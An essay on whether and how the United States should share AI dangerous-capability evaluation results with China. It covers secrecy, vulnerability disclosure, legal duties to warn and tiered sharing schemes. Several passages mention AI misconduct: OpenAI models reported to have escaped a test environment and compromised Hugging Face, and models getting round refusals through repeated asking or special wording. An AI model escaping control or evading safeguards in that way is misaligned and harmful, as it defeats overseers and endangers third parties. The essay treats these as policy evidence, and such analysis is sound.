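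In *Concealing and Revealing Clandestine Military Capabilities* (2021), an International Security podcast, Long illustrated this with submarines. In the 1960s the United States could track Soviet submarines that carried nuclear missiles, which gave it warning of a major war that it could hardly get in any other way. It believed the Soviets could fix the problem fairly easily, so it kept the ability secret. Then a spy ring led by John Walker, an American naval officer, revealed it. The Soviets built longer-range missiles and kept their submarines close to home, where they could protect them. By the 1980s the United States had regained some of its ability to find the submarines and thought the Soviets would have real trouble building quieter ones, so this time its admirals discussed the ability in testimony to Congress. A former policymaker told Green and Long that the aim was to show the Soviets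 that the problem was too hard to overcome.

Green and Long (2017), in *Invisible Doomsday Machines*, describe an extreme case of concealment. East German intelligence sources alleged that in the early 1980s the United States had an electronic warfare program called CANOPY WING, which could disrupt Soviet military command, including control of nuclear weapons. The Soviets could probably have easily fixed the weaknesses it relied on, so the United States had a strong reason to keep it secret.

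A working exploit, meaning code that uses a software flaw to break into a system, is much like CANOPY WING. The fix may be a few lines of code, and once the rival installs it, the exploit is useless. An overall score is more like the submarine tracking of the 1980s. If Beijing learns that American models are good at attacking networks in general, it has no single flaw to patch. It would have to improve its defenses broadly, which is slow and expensive, and it might be more cautious in the meantime.

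Britain and the United States have published scores of this kind. In July 2026 they tested Kimi K3, a new model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, and published the results in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). For comparison, they included results for the strongest American models with safeguards switched off. Those models completed an average of 28.5 of the 32 steps in "The Last Ones", the simulated corporate network from the Mythos Preview test. UK AISI and CAISI did not publish logs of the attacks. They released the report after administration officials had reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments. Perhaps the officials made an exception because the report was about a Chinese model and made American ones look good.

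AI complicates both of Green and Long's criteria. If a model can find thousands of flaws, no single exploit is unique, and losing one matters less than it used to. But a rival with a capable model can also find and fix flaws faster, so each exploit is easier to counter. It isn't obvious which effect is larger. Either way, the most valuable secret may be the method of getting a model to find flaws, and the danger in revealing it is that a rival will copy it.

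Copying is a general problem in applying Green and Long's theory to AI, because both of their criteria concern a rival that wants to counter a capability. *Clandestine Capabilities and Technological Diffusion Risks* (Allison, Herzog and colleagues, 2020), part of a published exchange with Green and Long, discusses the danger that technology will spread. A test score can be safe to reveal by Green and Long's criteria and still be an idea hazard, because it may prompt a rival to copy the capability. In *Selective Disclosure*, Mahnken sees an advantage in revealing just enough to make a competitor spend money on defenses against something it only partly understands, but with AI, the competitor might well spend the money on building the same thing.

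### How the government handles software flaws

The United States already has a procedure for a similar choice. When a federal agency learns of an unknown flaw in widely used software, officials from several agencies decide under the Vulnerabilities Equities Process whether to tell the maker or keep the flaw for spying and military operations. Under the charter the White House published in 2017, they must consider how many people use the product, how much damage an attacker could do, how likely others are to find the flaw, and what American agencies would gain by keeping it. The charter favors disclosure unless there is a clear, overriding reason for secrecy, and officials must review every year each flaw they keep.

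A log that contains a working attack on real software would fit the Vulnerabilities Equities Process easily, because it describes a flaw that someone can repair, after which the log is mostly harmless. An overall score does not fit, because it identifies no flaw for a software maker to repair. Elicitation methods don't fit either, since they stay useful for as long as models respond to them. Disclosure in the process also means telling a company that wants to fix the problem. Rivals find out later, when they study the patch, and by then careful users have installed it. The process therefore doesn't support sending Beijing an attack log, but it does count against keeping the log from Microsoft.

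Flaws that AI models find can take a separate route through Gold Eagle, the clearinghouse that the June order set up. The Treasury, the Department of War and the government's Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency manage it. According to the law firm Wiley's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing*, these agencies are meant to work with AI developers and operators of critical infrastructure to confirm, disclose and repair such flaws.

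Keeping a flaw secret carries its own risk. The NSA reportedly used EternalBlue, an exploit for Windows, for more than five years and warned Microsoft only when it feared that someone had stolen it. Microsoft issued a fix in March 2017. In April a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the exploit, and in May someone used it to spread WannaCry, a program that locked computers around the world, including many in British hospitals. A government that stored thousands of flaws found by AI would risk a much larger theft.

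### How long a secret stays useful

Keeping a capability secret is worth little once a rival has it too. Most estimates of the lead over rivals compare closed models with open-weight ones, which include the leading Chinese models. AISI has published its own measurements on cyber tasks, and its *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives a range for general ability based on outside data. Figueiredo (2026), in *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models*, quotes an estimate by Andrew Strait, a senior AISI official. The research group Epoch AI has also estimated the lead in general ability.

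| Estimate | What it covers | Lag behind the frontier |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, models from January to September 2025 | Cyber tasks | 6–10 months |
| AISI, GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Short cyber tasks | 4 months |
| AISI, GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Simulated networks | Just under 7 months |
| Strait, in Figueiredo | Open models against leading systems | 5–7 months |
| AISI, from outside data | General ability | 4–8 months |
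| Epoch AI | General ability | About 4 months |

Kimi K3 came out in July and averaged 17 steps on "The Last Ones", about the same as Claude Opus 4.6, which averaged 16 and came out about five months earlier, in February. Kimi K3 also finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts, only three months after Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it.

Kimi K3 was much further behind on harder work. ExploitBench tests whether a model can turn 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine into working exploits. Kimi K3 scored 32%, while the leading American models averaged 76.2%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The strongest American models achieved the most serious outcome, arbitrary code execution, on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws, and Kimi K3 achieved it on none. Arbitrary code execution lets an attacker run any program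 on the target machine. A single figure of four or seven months may therefore understate the lead in the skills that matter most to an intelligence agency. AISI says its own estimate does not predict whether open-weight models will match the jumps made by Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The figure may also overstate the lead, since China may have better models that it hasn't released.

These estimates also don't measure how much delay secrecy adds. If a rival would need five months to build an ability anyway, hiding a score delays it only by the time the score would have saved, which could be a week or nothing. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* concludes that the Soviets could have built a bomb within a few years without any spies, though it adds that even a slight gain in speed may have mattered strategically. The lag is more directly relevant to a particular exploit, because it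 shows roughly how soon a rival's own model could find the same flaw. Rivals' models may already be able to find some of these flaws. Aspen Digital's *Beyond Model Restrictions* reports that a researcher has used Kimi K3 to discover new vulnerabilities in real software.

A delay of a few months can be worth the trouble, because people who repair software work on about the same timescale. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in other companies' products, normally gives the maker 90 days to issue a fix and users another 30 days to install it before publishing the details, or about four months in all. Even a published fix takes time to reach everyone. WannaCry spread two months after Microsoft issued the patch, through computers whose owners had not installed it. Small organizations are likely to be among the slowest, and according to a summary from the Congressional Black Caucus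 Foundation, the order names rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities among those that should get better federal security tools. AISI likewise describes the gap between closed and open models as a short window in which defenders can prepare.

The months gained by withholding a result are valuable only if defenders use them. If the government hides a flaw from both Beijing and the software's maker, nobody fixes it, and American hospitals remain as exposed as before. The defensive argument therefore supports telling only the people who can fix the flaw, and it no longer applies once most users have installed the fix. The offensive argument supports keeping the flaw secret from the maker too, because an exploit is useful to the NSA only while the flaw stays open. In shared software, that means leaving it open at home as well. Officials who give both arguments for withholding the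 same log therefore need to choose between them.

### What rivals can find out for themselves

Rivals can test a released model without permission. The British and American institutes published their assessment of Kimi K3 a week after its release, and China can test any American model it can access. A government would gain very little by withholding a public model's score from tests run with its normal safeguards on, because a competent rival could measure roughly the same thing within days.

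A rival would still be unable to get several other results on its own. It can't test a model that the developer hasn't released, and it can't easily test one that is available only to selected companies. It usually has to test public models with the safeguards on, so it may underestimate what a model could do for someone who stole it. It could search for software flaws itself, but it wouldn't know which ones the Americans had already found. And if its testers are worse at elicitation, they will get less out of the same model.

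Americans can test Chinese models much more easily than China can test American ones, because China's leading developers often publish the weights. Anyone can then download the model, train it further and remove its safeguards. Removing them may not even be necessary. When DeepSeek's V4-Pro refused some of AISI's cyber tasks, the testers only had to ask again a few times. China can't examine a closed American model this thoroughly from outside. It would therefore usually learn more from an American test result with safeguards off than the United States would learn from the equivalent Chinese result.

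## The case for sharing results with rivals

People who favor sharing test results with Beijing focus on what a rival would do with the knowledge and who might get hurt without it. Washington has little reason to share if it counts only what it would learn in return. Some supporters argue that a badly guarded Chinese model endangers Americans, so warning its developer is in America's interest. Others argue that people handle AI more safely when they understand what it can do, and that this justifies some extra competition. Others argue on moral and legal grounds that whoever creates a danger owes a warning to the people exposed to it, including enemies.

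### Warning a rival for one's own sake

A Chinese model could harm Americans even if no one in Beijing wanted it to. Criminals could steal it, or download it if the developer published the weights. The model could also escape its developer's control, as OpenAI's models did in July when they left a test environment and compromised Hugging Face. Even an attack that stayed inside China might hurt Americans. *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) relays a warning from the scholars S. Alex Yang and Angela Huyue Zhang that a cyberattack that shut down much of China's manufacturing would affect the world about as much as the COVID pandemic did.

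A warning is worthwhile only if the developer is unaware of the danger or inclined to underrate it, the warning might change what the developer does, and giving it does less harm than leaving the developer ignorant. There is some evidence that Chinese developers take too few precautions. MacCarthy and Schonander cite an evaluation in which Kimi K2.5, an earlier model from Moonshot AI, refused requests for help with bioweapons less reliably than American models did. In The Korea Times' *The art of not making an AI safety deal with China*, the columnist Catherine Thorbecke cites a finding by the research group Concordia AI that only five of China's ten leading developers had reported safety test results with any release in the past year. The other five may have tested their models without reporting the results.

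In *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) make the general point that a country with a lead may share technology unilaterally when doing so serves its own interests. Their example is the United States, which gave the Soviet Union basic designs for locks on nuclear weapons in the early 1960s.

Warning a rival can benefit the country that gives the warning, as an example with invented numbers illustrates. Suppose an American institute finds that a new model can guide a novice through making a dangerous pathogen, and a Chinese developer six months behind plans to publish its model's weights. Without a warning, there is a 2% chance that someone will use the Chinese model in an attack that costs the United States $500 billion, so the expected cost is $10 billion. A warning has a 25% chance of getting the developer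 to take precautions it would otherwise have skipped, and those precautions would halve the risk. The warning therefore saves an expected 0.25 × 0.5 × $10 billion, or $1.25 billion. But the developer also learns from the warning that the ability is within reach and may hurry to build it, which costs the United States, say, $0.5 billion. On balance, the warning leaves the United States $0.75 billion better off, even if it gives no weight to Chinese lives.

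In general, a self-interested state should warn its rival if p × L × q × r is greater than C. Here p is the chance of a disaster without the warning, L is the state's own loss if it happens, q is the chance that the warning changes the developer's behavior, r is the share of the risk that the change removes, and C is the cost of disclosure. The answer flips easily:

| Illustrative case | Expected saving ($bn) | Cost of disclosure ($bn) | Net gain ($bn) |
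|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 1.25 | 0.50 | +0.75 |
| Developer is already careful (p is 0.4%) | 0.25 | 0.50 | −0.25 |
| Developer will probably ignore the warning (q is 4%) | 0.20 | 0.50 | −0.30 |
| Attack would mostly hurt other countries (L is $100bn) | 0.25 | 0.50 | −0.25 |
| Result contains material the rival can use | 1.25 | 3.00 | −1.75 |

A warning can be worth giving even if it probably won't work. With the other numbers in the example unchanged, it breaks even at a 10% chance that the developer acts on it. But nobody knows the real values of p or C to within a factor of ten, so the calculation can show what the decision depends on but not whether to share the results.

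A developer can't recall a model's weights once it has published them, so a warning has to arrive before then. Open models trail the frontier by a few months, and those are the same months in which a test result is worth keeping secret. If officials wait until the result is no longer worth keeping secret before telling Beijing, the warning will probably come too late to do any good.

The best reply to the self-interest argument is that the United States can protect itself without telling China anything. It can repair the software in its own hospitals, which keeps out Chinese, Russian and American criminals. This reply is strong for cyberattacks, at least where a patch exists, but weaker for biological threats, because a new vaccine takes months to make and distribute, and a pathogen released anywhere can reach everyone.

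A second reply is that the Chinese government doesn't want a Chinese model to kill Chinese citizens either, so Chinese developers have reasons to take precautions without being told. An American warning adds little if their own testers can predict what the next model will do. It adds most when the result would surprise them, but surprising results also create the greatest idea hazard. The self-interest argument is therefore strongest when a Chinese developer is about to reach the ability anyway and hasn't noticed.

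### Whether better-informed people take more care

In July 2023 Paul Christiano, an American researcher who then ran the Alignment Research Center, argued that sharing information about what AI systems can do lowers the risk from them, even if it also attracts investment. The center's testing team, which later became METR, was publishing rather little, and Christiano wanted it to publish more, including test tasks, results for particular systems and descriptions of their strengths and weaknesses. He was writing mainly about language-model agents, programs that use a language model to work through a task in steps. He was willing to reveal small improvements in their design if testers couldn't easily separate these from the results. Although he wasn't discussing China, rivals can read anything that is public, so if he is right, their access to the results is a weaker reason to withhold them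 than it seems.

Christiano's main reason for sharing results was that people who underestimate a system take too few precautions with it. A company decides how much to spend on guarding a model by estimating how much harm a thief could do with it, which depends on the model's capabilities. Even a cautious company can take too few precautions if, for instance, it wrongly assumes its model can't tell a test from real use. Christiano also expected evidence of dangerous capabilities to be a major driver of government policy, and thought clear evidence would make reckless policies harder to defend. He believed a realistic improvement in understanding could cut the risk by tens of percent.

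He thought publishing results would speed up AI progress less than one might expect. The people pushing hardest to build powerful AI already know roughly what their systems can do, so published results mostly inform everyone else. Those pushing hardest are also short of chips and trained staff, so extra enthusiasm speeds up their work less than it would in a neglected field.

His last point was that speeding up AI now can slow it down later. Suppose a published result attracts investment that speeds up AI by one day. Some of that money pays for easy improvements that developers would otherwise have made later, and Christiano guessed that this slows later progress by about half a day, though he was sympathetic to estimates from zero to 0.9 days. He also guessed that an extra day is worth about twice as much once AI is very powerful, because researchers can then study dangerous systems directly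 and governments are paying attention. On these figures, the half-day gained later makes up for the day lost now. If later progress doesn't slow at all, nothing makes up for the lost day. He still thought that faster investment was somewhat harmful on balance, but he put the benefits of sharing at five to ten times the harm, which he called a wild guess.

Most of the disagreement in the comments was about agents. Christiano thought better agents might be good for safety because they work in steps that people can read. One commenter expected developers to switch to training agents as a whole on complicated tasks, making them much harder to check. Developers have since relied heavily on this kind of training, so the commenter seems to have been closer to right, although many models still write out their reasoning. The same commenter still thought sharing results was probably good, and another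 pointed out that the case for understanding capabilities doesn't depend on the claim about agents. Christiano agreed that either argument was enough to justify sharing.

Other commenters worried more about the sharing itself. One feared that companies would compete for the best score on a dangerous test, and suggested publishing only the highest score on each task across all models. The testing team replied that it had published how many agents completed each task, which also made models hard to compare. AISI's chart names the models, which makes them easier to compare. Another commenter distinguished tests that copy what users will soon try anyway, which give away little, from tests that use a stronger method nobody else would have found yet, which may give rivals a real improvement. Someone else asked what the testers would do if they happened to find a large improvement, and wanted them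 to be ready to stop sharing.

Events in 2026 partly support Christiano's prediction about policy. Claude Mythos Preview appeared in April. By early May the American government was considering a review of new models before release, and MacCarthy and Schonander called the model an apparent "gamechanger". Also in May, the American and Chinese governments agreed to restart official talks on AI safety. But Anthropic had announced what the model could do and restricted access to it, so it is hard to say how much AISI's published scores contributed. The American government's response also included a classified benchmark and an instruction to CAISI to stop publishing. Officials who learned that a model was dangerous decided to share less, a possibility that Christiano's estimate did not account for.

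The July break-in at Hugging Face is evidence for his claim that even developers who test their models can underestimate them. It is less relevant to sharing, since OpenAI already knew more about its own models than it could have learned from any published score. The accounts published afterwards helped other people. Thorbecke reports that Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, sometimes wonders what would have happened without disclosure, and wants "100x more transparency in AI".

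It is also hard to tell whether publication has sped up rivals. AISI's report on Mythos Preview may have encouraged Moonshot to work on cyber skills, but Moonshot released Kimi K3 only three months later, so much of the work on it was probably already under way.

The argument assumes that the people who learn most from published results are not the ones who speed up development. That assumption is plausible for American journalists and legislators, but it is the weakest part of the argument when applied to rival states. A Chinese minister is also an outsider who could learn a lot from a clear score, and could respond with stricter rules, a larger budget, or both.

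### Whether enemies are owed a warning

The moral argument for sharing applies whether or not the holder of the results gains from it. If an American model puts people in Shanghai in danger and they can't find this out themselves, Americans who know about the danger owe them a warning, even though they are citizens of a rival state. International law has a similar principle, and the main precedent is the International Court of Justice's *Corfu Channel Case (Merits)* (1949).

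On 22 October 1946 two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters, in a channel that minesweepers had cleared and checked. Forty-five men died. Britain and Albania were on bad terms. An Albanian battery had fired toward British cruisers in the same waters that May, and Britain had not yet decided whether to establish diplomatic relations. Britain alleged that Albania had arranged for Yugoslav warships to lay the mines, but the court found no proof of this and never determined who laid them.

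It held Albania responsible anyway, by 11 votes to 5, because the Albanian government must have known about the mines. Laying them would have taken at least two hours, some of it within about 500 meters of the shore, and Albania was watching its coast closely. A journal comment, *Corfu Channel Case*, records that the Soviet judge, Krylov, dissented on this part of the judgment. The court said that Albania should have told shipping in general about the minefield and warned the approaching ships. IILJ's *Summary of Relevant Aspects of Corfu Channel Case (Merits)* (2016) reproduces its reasons, which begin with "elementary considerations of humanity, even more exacting in peace than in war". The court also relied on the freedom of navigation and on each state's duty not to knowingly let others use its territory to violate other states' rights.

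Two features of the judgment carry over to AI. Albania's duty came from knowing about the mines, regardless of who had laid them, so a government that has tested a dangerous model can't excuse its silence by saying that a private company owns the model. The exposed country also had no right to investigate for itself. The court held unanimously that Britain had violated Albanian sovereignty when it swept the channel without permission in November.

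But Albania's mines were already in the water. Nobody would say it had to announce mines it kept in a warehouse, and a dangerous model on a developer's own computers seems more like a stored mine. The comparison changes when the developer is about to release the model or someone steals it. It is also less reassuring since the Hugging Face break-in, which was roughly as if the mines had floated out of the warehouse during an inspection.

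Governments have written more specific duties to warn into treaties. The Soviet Union said nothing publicly about the Chernobyl accident in April 1986 until radiation had reached Sweden. Five months later, governments agreed on the *1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (Centre for International Law, 1986). A state must immediately tell the International Atomic Energy Agency and the countries at risk what happened, when and where if an accident releases or is likely to release radioactive material and may affect another country's safety. It must then supply details that help them limit the damage, such as the cause of the accident and the weather forecast, but it can give these in confidence.

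The convention requires states to notify others only after an accident, even if no one has been hurt. A test showing that a reactor could melt down doesn't trigger it. The facilities it covers include every nuclear reactor but not nuclear weapons, and states "may" report accidents outside its scope but don't have to. Under a similar rule for AI, a government might have to report that a model had escaped or that someone had stolen its weights, but not the model's scores on dangerous-capability tests.

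WHO's *International Health Regulations (IHR 2005)* (2005) define an event as either an outbreak of disease or "an occurrence that creates a potential for disease", which would cover a dangerous laboratory leak before anyone fell ill. A state must assess such events and tell the World Health Organization within 24 hours of the assessment if one may become an international emergency. The definition could be stretched to cover a test showing that a model can help make a pathogen, but the test itself creates no potential for disease, because someone would still have to obtain the model, decide to use it and succeed.

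The regulations are perhaps more useful as a model for how to warn a rival. The state reports to the WHO, which generally doesn't pass the report on to other governments until, for example, the disease has spread across borders or the country can't contain it. A rival therefore gets the information when it needs to act on it.

The closest parallel to sharing a test result is in the *2001 Draft Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities* (available from the Centre for International Law), written by the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts. Under the articles, a state must assess the risk to other countries before it authorizes a hazardous activity. If it finds a risk of significant harm, which includes a small chance of disaster, it must send the assessment and the technical information behind it to the countries likely to be affected. It must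 then wait up to six months for their response before deciding. Under this rule, a country would share a worrying test result before any harm occurred.

There are several obstacles to applying the articles to AI. They are not a treaty, and Pemmaraju (2023) recalls in *Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities* that the UN General Assembly merely "took note" of them. They cover only harm that an activity causes through its "physical consequences", which fits a chemical plant better than a model that gives advice to a criminal. They also let a state withhold information vital to its national security or to protecting industrial secrets, as long as it cooperates in good faith and shares as much as it can. Most of what the US government would want to keep from China could fall under one of those exceptions.

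General international law may still require notice in some cases. The International Court of Justice found in its *Judgment of 16 December 2015* (2015) that Nicaragua didn't have to notify and consult Costa Rica about dredging a river, because the dredging created no risk of significant harm across the border. That suggests the court could have required both if there had been such a risk. But no existing rule clearly obliges a government to report a capability score to a rival while the model remains under control.

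The moral duty to warn is probably somewhat wider than the legal one. It is strongest when people abroad are about to be exposed and could protect themselves if they knew, such as when a developer is about to release a model that can break into software their hospitals use. It is weak when the model is locked away and they could do nothing with the warning. So a measured capability can create a duty to warn before an accident, though the measurement alone usually isn't enough.

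The strongest reply is that a warning to foreign hospitals will also reach a foreign army. Albania could announce a minefield without making the British navy more dangerous, but disclosing an AI test result could sometimes make a rival's military more dangerous. However, the court required Albania to reveal that the mines were there, not how to build them. It also required a notice to all shipping rather than a private message to the British Admiralty. A government could often meet a similar duty by warning the public or telling the companies that maintain the software. The duty to warn foreigners therefore doesn't by itself require a channel to the Chinese government, and it does very little to justify sharing elicitation methods or attack logs.

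A legal duty based on knowledge could also backfire, because a government that has to report whatever dangers its tests reveal has a reason to test less. The court partly avoided this problem by inferring what Albania must have known, but guessing what a model would have done in a test that nobody ran is much harder than seeing ships off a coast.

### Who wants more sharing

More people want to talk to rivals about AI risks than want to give them test results. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution wanted the May summit between Presidents Trump and Xi to lead to, among other things, "sharing limited information about AI misuse or safety incidents". MacCarthy and Schonander agree with him and would also exchange the best methods of red teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) in areas such as biological and chemical weapons. Bucknall and 21 colleagues, including the computer scientist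 Yoshua Bengio, are more wary. They think it is harder to cooperate on evaluation than on shared safety protocols or ways of verifying claims, partly because a numerical test can guide someone trying to build a dangerous ability. They don't rule it out, but suggest starting with less sensitive subjects, such as whether models produce false or biased content.

Thorbecke wants "mutual visibility", meaning that each government should know what the other fears about AI's capabilities and what it is doing about them. She quotes Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, who warns that leaders will otherwise "assume the worst" about each other. Some former American officials support dialogue mainly for what the United States would learn. In *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, Chow (2026) quotes Jeannette Chu, once the senior export control attaché at the embassy in Beijing,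 who called dialogue "self-preservation". Chu said it offered a view of China's successes and failures, and asked whether Americans wanted to cut themselves off from understanding Chinese vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit it". This is a good argument for American participation, but it won't encourage Beijing to share information.

Thorbecke's column in The Korea Times also quotes President Xi, who in July called for AI to remain "always under human control" and opposed "placing one country's security over that of others". The second phrase resembles the moral argument that foreigners' safety counts too, but he also objected to "overstretching the national security concept", which sounds like a complaint about American export controls. Xi did not offer or request test results in these remarks. The column also cites a warning from Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to China's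 state broadcaster, that Washington could use the talks to hold back Chinese technology. Yang and Zhang are more enthusiastic and want both governments to put reducing AI risks "at the top of their agenda", but they are scholars and don't speak for Beijing. The two governments announced a channel for AI incidents in September, but agreeing to report accidents is a much smaller step than agreeing to disclose a model's capabilities before it has done any harm.

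## The case for sharing only part of a result

One test can produce both a log of a working attack, which would be dangerous in a rival's hands, and a warning that a model has crossed a danger threshold, which might lead the rival to guard its own models better. Supporters of partial sharing can therefore accept most of the arguments on both sides. They decide separately who should get each layer of a result, from the one-line finding to the logs and the weaknesses in the safeguards, and when. The most detailed proposals concern sharing among allies and colleagues, so they need some adapting to apply to rivals.

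### A scheme for allied institutes

In November 2024 nine countries and the European Union set up the International Network of AI Safety Institutes to improve their testing methods together. It is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists the members, which include Britain, the United States, Japan and Kenya but not China. At the network's first meeting, members committed to sharing the results of domestic evaluations "as appropriate". More than a year later, they still listed what to share as an open question in AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*.

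*Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (Thurnherr, 2025) proposed a way to decide what to share. It starts with information that would be useful to share, perhaps because it would save other institutes work or help them agree on standards. An official then asks whether the information could advance AI capabilities or increase national security risks if it leaked, and whether it includes sensitive proprietary material, such as a developer's trade secrets. Each answer can be no, unclear or yes.

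| Answers | Class | What to do | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| No to both | "No brainer" | Share with the whole network | Testing standards, testing software, definitions of an AI incident |
| At least one unclear, neither yes | "Gray area" | Decide case by case | Detailed test methods, capability forecasts, results for released models |
| At least one yes | "High trust" | Keep from the network for now, but perhaps share with a trusted ally | Results for unreleased models, model weights, reports of break-ins at developers |

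Thurnherr classifies the same test result differently once the developer releases the model. Before release, a leak could do the most commercial and strategic damage, and the developer might stop giving an institute access that it often has no legal power to demand. Release reduces these risks but doesn't remove them, so Thurnherr moves the results only to the gray area.

Thurnherr admits that the categories are too broad. A biology score and a score for writing fake news stories would fall in the same category, even though leaking the biology score could do far more harm.

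The private route between two allies is also less dependable than the scheme suggests. In September 2026 the Trump administration asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until American authorities had reviewed them, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security Institute*, noted that Anthropic had declined twice in a month to submit a model to AISI. The administration reversed its request in October, according to a Telegraph report cited in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* reported that AISI was testing the latest models again, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka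 Narayan, said that a country relying on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

### When the recipient is a rival

Thurnherr's scheme is based on what would happen if information leaked, and a leak from an allied institute is only a possibility. If a result shared with the network has, say, a 5% chance of reaching Beijing, sending it straight to Beijing makes the expected harm from Chinese use of it twenty times as large. Some results worth sharing with Japan would therefore not be worth sharing with Beijing.

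The benefits also change when the other party is a rival. Thurnherr hopes that common standards will stop developers from moving to whichever country has the weakest rules, which would be at least as useful between rivals as between allies. Building up other institutes' testing skills is a clear benefit among allies but partly a drawback with a rival, because people who learn to draw out a model's dangerous abilities can do so for their own military.

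An American official who can't tell whether a detailed test method would help China is unlikely to share it. Testing standards, incident definitions and general testing software are still easy to share. AISI's testing platform, Inspect, is open-source, so Chinese testers can already download it.

### The Frontier Model Forum's tiers

The Frontier Model Forum sorts information from biological tests by audience. Developers would tell the public the study's aim, general method, limitations and main findings, including the overall level of risk with and without safeguards. A trusted network of government agencies, vetted researchers, other developers and suppliers would also see the detailed methods and most of the analysis. A model's training data, its specific weaknesses and private test questions would go only to people who need them to guard against the model's risks.

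The Forum marks many of these items as dependent on the result. For example, developers would normally name the model they tested, but not if the name would point criminals to an unreleased model that is both dangerous and badly guarded. Some experts wanted more openness when a developer claims its model can't do something, partly so others can check the claim. When a model crosses a threshold, the developer may publish little more than the level of risk.

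This flexibility can reveal what a developer meant to withhold. If a developer publishes ten pages about each harmless model and then two sentences about the next one, a foreign intelligence service can guess why. Soviet managers drew similar conclusions from the gaps in the Smyth Report. Developers could avoid the problem by publishing the same few items every time, whatever the test results, though the public would learn less about the harmless models.

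The Forum doesn't mention rival states. A Chinese official could read whatever it publishes, but would presumably not count as part of a trusted network.

### Joint research with a rival

Bucknall and colleagues examined cooperation between rivals in four areas of safety research: verification, written protocols, shared infrastructure such as computing clusters, and evaluation. In each area they asked whether cooperation would advance AI in general, help a rival catch up, expose other secrets, or give the rival a chance to do damage, for instance by planting a hidden flaw in jointly written software.

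Protocols did best, with minimal risk on all four counts, because they mostly record what both sides already know. Verification came next, since it usually confirms a claim one side has already made and the parties can limit in advance what an inspection will reveal. Under the Open Skies Treaty, for example, countries let foreign aircraft photograph their territory, but only with certified sensors of an agreed resolution. Evaluation and infrastructure carried more risk. The researchers rated infrastructure slightly worse, though they thought general testing software was probably fine.

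Testing a model's dangerous capabilities can be risky because testers have to draw out its best performance, and the methods they use can also improve products. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of telling a model to "think step by step". Testers use this instruction, and it works so well that developers now build it into some products. A test of cyber or biological skills also contains expert knowledge about what makes an attack hard, and a joint test may give each side access to the other's models and computers.

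The researchers rated joint research, so their ratings apply more directly to test tasks and elicitation methods than to a score. They also left the benefits of cooperation for later work. Protocols are safe to share largely because they contain so little new information, which also means a Chinese developer couldn't learn of a danger from them. But sharing them could help each side understand what the other means by a dangerous model, which would make later warnings easier to understand.

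### One result, three recipients

An invented case shows how the schemes divide a result. Suppose an American institute tests an unreleased model called Heron on 200 biology questions chosen for their relevance to weapons. With its safeguards off, Heron answers 150 correctly, while specialists average 110, which puts it over its developer's danger threshold. The testers spent 300 hours on elicitation. With the safeguards on, Heron refuses almost everything, but one tester finds a way of wording requests that gets past the refusals.

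Thurnherr's scheme and the Forum's tiers would sort the layers roughly as follows. Neither mentions full records, and Thurnherr doesn't mention weaknesses in safeguards, so those entries are inferred from the schemes' reasoning.

| Layer | Thurnherr's class | Forum's tier | Allied institute | Competing developer | Rival state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heron crossed the threshold | High trust until release, then gray area | Public | Before release, if trusted | At release | At release |
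| Scores | High trust until release, then gray area | Total public, breakdown for trusted network | Before release, if trusted | Total at release, breakdown through the network | Total at release |
| The 200 questions | Gray area | One censored example public, the rest trusted or private | Case by case | Perhaps some, through the network | Censored example |
| Elicitation methods | Gray area | Hours spent public, details trusted or private | Case by case | Perhaps, through the network | Hours spent |
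| Full records | High trust | Private | Only to check the work | No | No |
| The wording that beats the safeguards | High trust | Private until fixed, or for about 12 months | If it can help with the repair | That such a weakness exists; details after the repair | After the repair, if at all |

The schemes disagree most about who should learn, before a model's release, that it has crossed the threshold. Thurnherr would keep the finding from most of the network, while the Forum would generally publish it. The institute could try to satisfy both by announcing that an unnamed model had crossed the threshold. But there are only five major American developers, so competitors would soon have a good idea whose model it was.

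Thurnherr and the Forum also see competing developers differently. Thurnherr sees them as companies that might profit from a leak, because the institute has to keep the trust of the company whose model it tested. The Forum represents developers, who can agree to share their own secrets with one another.

The rival state's column contains almost nothing that the public wouldn't also get, so partial sharing with a rival mostly amounts to deciding what to publish and when. The wording that gets past the safeguards may be an exception. Publishing it would help criminals, but if it also works on a Chinese model, a private message would let that model's developer fix the fault. The Forum would give such details to people who need them to reduce the risk, and by that reasoning the Chinese developer qualifies. Once Heron's developer had fixed its own model, sending the wording would do the United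 States little harm, and it might be safer than sending the elicitation methods, which no repair can make harmless.

### Where safety and capability overlap

Partial sharing depends on officials being able to separate information that makes AI safer from information that makes it more capable. Thurnherr doubts that this is always possible, since research that makes a model safer often makes it more reliable too, and a reliable model is more useful to everyone, including armies. Bucknall and colleagues cite the example of training a model to give answers that people rate highly, which can make it both safer and more capable.

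Even a one-sentence result can be hard to share in part. The news that Heron crossed the threshold is both a warning and an idea hazard, and editing can't remove the hazard while keeping the warning. The sender can only choose when to share the news and with whom.

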